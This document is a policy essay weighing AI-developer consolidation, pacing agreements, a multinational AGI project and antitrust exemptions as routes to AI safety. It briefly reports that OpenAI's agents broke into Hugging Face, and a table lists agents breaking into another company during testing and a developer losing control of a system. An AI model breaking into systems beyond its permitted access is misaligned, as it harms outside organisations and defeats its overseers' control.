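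Foreign developers limit the lead more firmly. If every American developer merged tomorrow, the new company would be roughly four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese models, according to recent estimates. That is a longer lead than OpenAI or Google has now, since they keep overtaking each other. But it is shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026) hoped for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. A merged company might extend its lead by keeping its best models private.

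### Whether developers spend a lead on safety

A developer with a lead has time to take more care, but it can also use that time to sell more products or get further ahead. OpenAI had the strongest public model for much of the year after it released GPT-4. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led its alignment work, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Leike was one unhappy employee, but he was well placed to know how OpenAI had used its time.

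Even a fairly prudent leader might use part of its lead to advance capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's threshold model, the leader's best plan can be to develop capabilities somewhat past the point where they are safe, then stop until either safety research or its rival catches up.

By its own account, Anthropic is a more hopeful example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to act on its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when it had a choice.

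The argument for consolidation would be stronger if a buyer had to use its lead over rivals to do more safety work. Merger authorities can attach conditions to a deal, but they normally do so to protect competition. A private contract is a weak substitute because outsiders may not be able to check whether it works. They never learned, for example, whether DeepMind's ethics board had any power. The remaining option is legislation, but a law could require the same care from developers that hadn't merged.

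### One owner's mistakes and ambitions

Whether several developers make fewer serious mistakes than one depends on how they respond to each other's warnings. Suppose each developer has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw, independently of the others. Three developers will all miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time, so three are much safer than one if a single warning is enough to stop everybody. But if each ignores the others and releases whatever it believes is safe, the chance that at least one releases a flawed system is 49 per cent.

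Actual developers are somewhere in between. They share some warnings, but they also use similar methods and may miss the same flaws. An outside company can still provide a valuable check. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) notes that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR, OpenAI and Hugging Face each published a separate account. If OpenAI had owned Hugging Face, Hugging Face might have been slower to publish its account.

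A single owner is easier to supervise in some respects. A regulator could concentrate its inspectors there, and thieves would have fewer copies of the most dangerous weights to steal. But employees who objected to a decision would have no comparable employer to move to, and a government that relied on the company's AI would find it hard to shut it down. Altman has argued for spreading the technology because of the danger of a single owner. Euronews (2026) quotes him as saying that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is for nobody to have the ring.

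An owner with good intentions could still be wrong about whether its system was safe, and consolidation would remove some of the people most likely to notice the mistake. The argument for having fewer developers seems weakest where it assumes the remaining owner would handle safety well, because buying rivals does not make a company more competent or trustworthy.

### What customers and insurers can do

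Competition can also give developers reasons to be careful. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Zuckerberg argued after the September calls for a slowdown that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. Rivals can win customers by publicising each other's failures. Insurers can charge careless companies more, or inspect them before offering cover, as American boiler insurers did in the nineteenth century.

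Air travel seems to support this view only in part. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the former homeland security official Nick Reese suggests judging success in AI as we do in air travel, where people expect flights to be on time and don't tolerate crashes. But airlines have regulators who can ground aircraft and investigators who publish the causes of accidents. Even with these safeguards, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recounts. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Even pilots didn't know about the fault in the flight software, so passengers had little chance to reward Airbus for safer software.

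Customers put the most pressure on developers when they suffer the harm themselves and can tell what caused it.

| Harm | Who suffers it | How customers are likely to respond |
|---|---|---|
| False answers or broken code | The customer | They notice quickly and may change supplier |
| An agent deletes or leaks the customer's files | The customer and its own clients | They complain, sue or leave |
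| A criminal uses a model in a cyberattack | Organisations that may never have bought it | Most don't notice, and criminals prefer weaker safeguards |
| Agents break into another company during a test | The other company | They hear about it only if somebody publishes it |
| A terrorist gets help with a biological weapon, or a developer loses control of a system | The public | They find out too late to choose a safer supplier |

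Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes the catastrophic risks of AI as diffuse and borne largely by people who are not party to any transaction. Courts can order a developer to compensate victims, but it can't pay more than it has. If a company worth 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm worth 100,000, the expected harm is 1,000, but the company's own expected loss is at most 10. An insurer that agreed to cover the first 500 would base its price only on those 500.

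Insurers may also refuse to cover AI-related claims. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude such claims from business policies. Amodei and thezvi disagree about much else, but both want developers to remain legally liable for harm and think liability can't ensure safety without regulation.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

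Amodei hopes that a careful developer can also change its rivals' behaviour, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic would publish safety techniques that others could adopt, and show by example that a careful company can succeed. In his November essay, he says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Much of the pressure on other developers comes from recruitment. When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

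The history of safety frameworks fits his account. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind the following May. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so the other two companies were not responding only to Anthropic's example.

The strongest criticism is that Anthropic has to compete in the race towards superintelligence to influence the race towards better safety. Amodei admits that his strategy works better for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi argues that Anthropic therefore encourages others to pursue superintelligence as well as better safety, which isn't worthwhile if Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low. thezvi also notes that Amodei concedes the strategy works to some extent from behind, which weakens the case for being first.

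Anthropic's reputation could do harm too. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that the company's staff are sincerely worried but says that by building AI they make it seem "okay for anybody to build AI". This is hard to test because other companies already had strong commercial reasons to build AI.

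OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, but thezvi reports that neither company has fully kept that promise, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. Rivals seem willing to copy a visible practice, but they may weaken it when it starts to hurt their business.

The race to the top also depends on competition between developers. Recruits and staff can put pressure on a developer to improve its safety standards by choosing a more careful rival, and a sole developer would not face that pressure. If Amodei is right about how standards spread, buying up the other developers would remove one of the forces that improve those standards.

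### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Developers can also stay separate and agree to stop racing at a critical point. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

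OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed this promise and a cap on investors' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Its new principles of April 2026 left out the promise, and Euronews concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the clause unchanged. It is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by the clause.

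The trigger would be hard to apply even if OpenAI intended to keep its word. OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival was "value-aligned" and whether its system would count as AGI, and it would have a strong commercial reason to answer no. It would also have to estimate the rival's progress without seeing the rival's unreleased models.

How the clause applies also depends on what "success" means. If it means building AGI at any time in those two years, several developers could have a better-than-even chance at once, and the Charter doesn't say which of them OpenAI should help. If it means building AGI first, at most one developer can have such a chance. Three equally advanced developers would each have a chance of about a third or less, so the clause might not apply in the close race it was meant to prevent.

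A less demanding arrangement would tie pauses to test results. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies its rivals. The rivals pause work on similar models while researchers study the danger, and everyone resumes after meeting agreed safety standards. Nobody has to decide who is closest to AGI, but the developers still need tests that detect the danger in time.

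Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* relays a report that the three companies are working on an industry standards body, and that Altman told employees the American government couldn't be relied on to take the lead. Such a body could spread warnings without putting everything under one owner. However, aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors can release their models.

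### A single national or international project

Governments could go further than a merger by putting all frontier development into one project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, which it compares with three alternatives.

An international project would be more likely than regulated private companies to have a monopoly, which would reduce racing and leave more time to deal with dangerous systems. Government involvement might also improve security. But the project would concentrate power and might produce fewer new ideas.

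A project run by the United States alone would probably involve less bureaucracy, and its secrets would probably be easier to protect because fewer people would have access to them. An international one would be more legitimate and would limit any single country's power, including its ability to use AI to establish a dictatorship. Its members might also gain a larger lead by pooling resources. A project led by the United Nations would be even more legitimate and more likely to include China, but Forethought considers it less feasible and worries about stalemate in the Security Council.

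Forethought's preferred design borrows from Intelsat, the international organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States and eight other countries would found the project, and members would ban frontier training runs outside it. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Releasing a model's weights or changing its basic aims would require a two-thirds majority and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. To stop the United States from taking over, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

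This design addresses two weaknesses of a commercial purchase. Members couldn't legally start a competing project, and several governments would have a say in the riskiest decisions. Countries outside the project would receive a share of the benefits if they stopped training frontier models, which would give them less reason to race.

The project might still speed AI up. Forethought proposes training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise undertake, so that the project is far enough ahead to stop at dangerous moments. Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive earlier in return for more control over it. That is a bad trade if the project then doesn't stop, or if China responds with a larger effort of its own. The protections against an American takeover would also have to work even though half the data centres would be in the United States.

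Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress. A developer with a monopoly on AGI would have the most freedom to slow down, but it would also do the most damage if the people in charge were wrong.

### How competition law treats a slowdown

Private companies can't freely agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms (the "rule of reason"), but they condemn some agreements outright. A classic example is an agreement between competitors to limit output, and Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as one.

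| Arrangement | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| A company slows down alone | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Rivals exchange technical warnings about attacks | Usually acceptable if they keep prices and business plans out of it |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but still risky because one company's failed test stops another's work |
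| Rivals sign an agreement to pause | A court might condemn it without considering its benefits |
| A law requires every developer to pause | The problem largely disappears, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

To make a pause believable, companies would want written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but these would increase the legal danger by helping to prove that an agreement exists. Even if a court applied the rule of reason, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In a 1978 case, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competition on price would endanger the public, calling the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

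Some lawyers are more optimistic. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, thinks that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. This doctrine can allow a restriction if a legitimate joint project reasonably needs it. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers made things harder for themselves by asking for a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols that would have led to later releases.

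The antitrust risk of a safety standard also depends on its content. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers that agreed on a maximum level of safety would risk similar penalties, whereas a minimum standard that left each free to do more would be easier to defend.

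Sharing safety research is much less controversial. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that a 2014 government statement reassured companies about exchanging technical information on cyber threats. The article suggests a similar approach for weaknesses in AI models, but says the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that an existing law on joint research also gives only partial protection.

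Official guidance could make the boundary clearer. According to aicentral, the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 and had issued no replacement by July. In reply to the inquiry, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours, meaning defined kinds of safety and security work that the authorities would promise not to challenge. But such a promise wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses.

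### The exemptions proposed in 2026

Only Congress can create a new antitrust exemption. A June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have protected companies that shared information for specified purposes. To use the exemption, a company would have had to prove that it acted in good faith and only for those purposes. The exemption would not have covered price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts.

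The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, would also protect agreements made exclusively to reduce certain AI security risks. It covers information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*). Senators tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A company might argue that the wording protects an agreement to delay a dangerous model, but it would have to show that the agreement had no commercial purpose, which would be difficult if the delay also protected the company's lead.

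Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for a narrow exemption of this kind, partly because American developers are not working together to stop distillation. An exemption for that purpose could extend the leading developers' advantage without slowing them down.

Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption to discuss safety with each other. In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but OpenAI's chief lobbyist said its safety talks with Anthropic and Google didn't require one, The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

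American officials were mostly unsympathetic. Mondaq quotes Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", a reference to barriers that keep competitors out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's competition division, took a similar view but offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

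Coordinating to slow AI progress already carries legal risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers did this. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether slowing down together counted as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

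### Whether exemptions would protect incumbents

A slowdown could help the leading companies stay ahead. Il Foglio calls Amodei's proposal a kind of cartel and objects especially to his plan to make rivals admit evaluators. Anthropic has accepted this burden voluntarily, but would gain an advantage if governments imposed it on competitors less able to bear it.

Hiring an outside evaluator could be expensive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as one. A contract that size would use up most of the $1.2 billion that Jeff Dean's new company has raised. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a related complaint in a post quoted by The Indian Express, arguing that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Gomez has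 a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with the companies asking for a waiver.

A proposal can help an incumbent and still reduce a real danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous, but objects to trusting the company that is winning to set the pace. This seems a better criticism than dismissing the whole concern as a sales tactic, because it allows for a public authority to set the limits.

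In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Legislators could apply the rules only to training runs above a very high threshold of computing power, which would affect Anthropic and Google long before a start-up with forty employees. But such a threshold would miss a small company whose breakthrough let it reach the same abilities with much less computing power.
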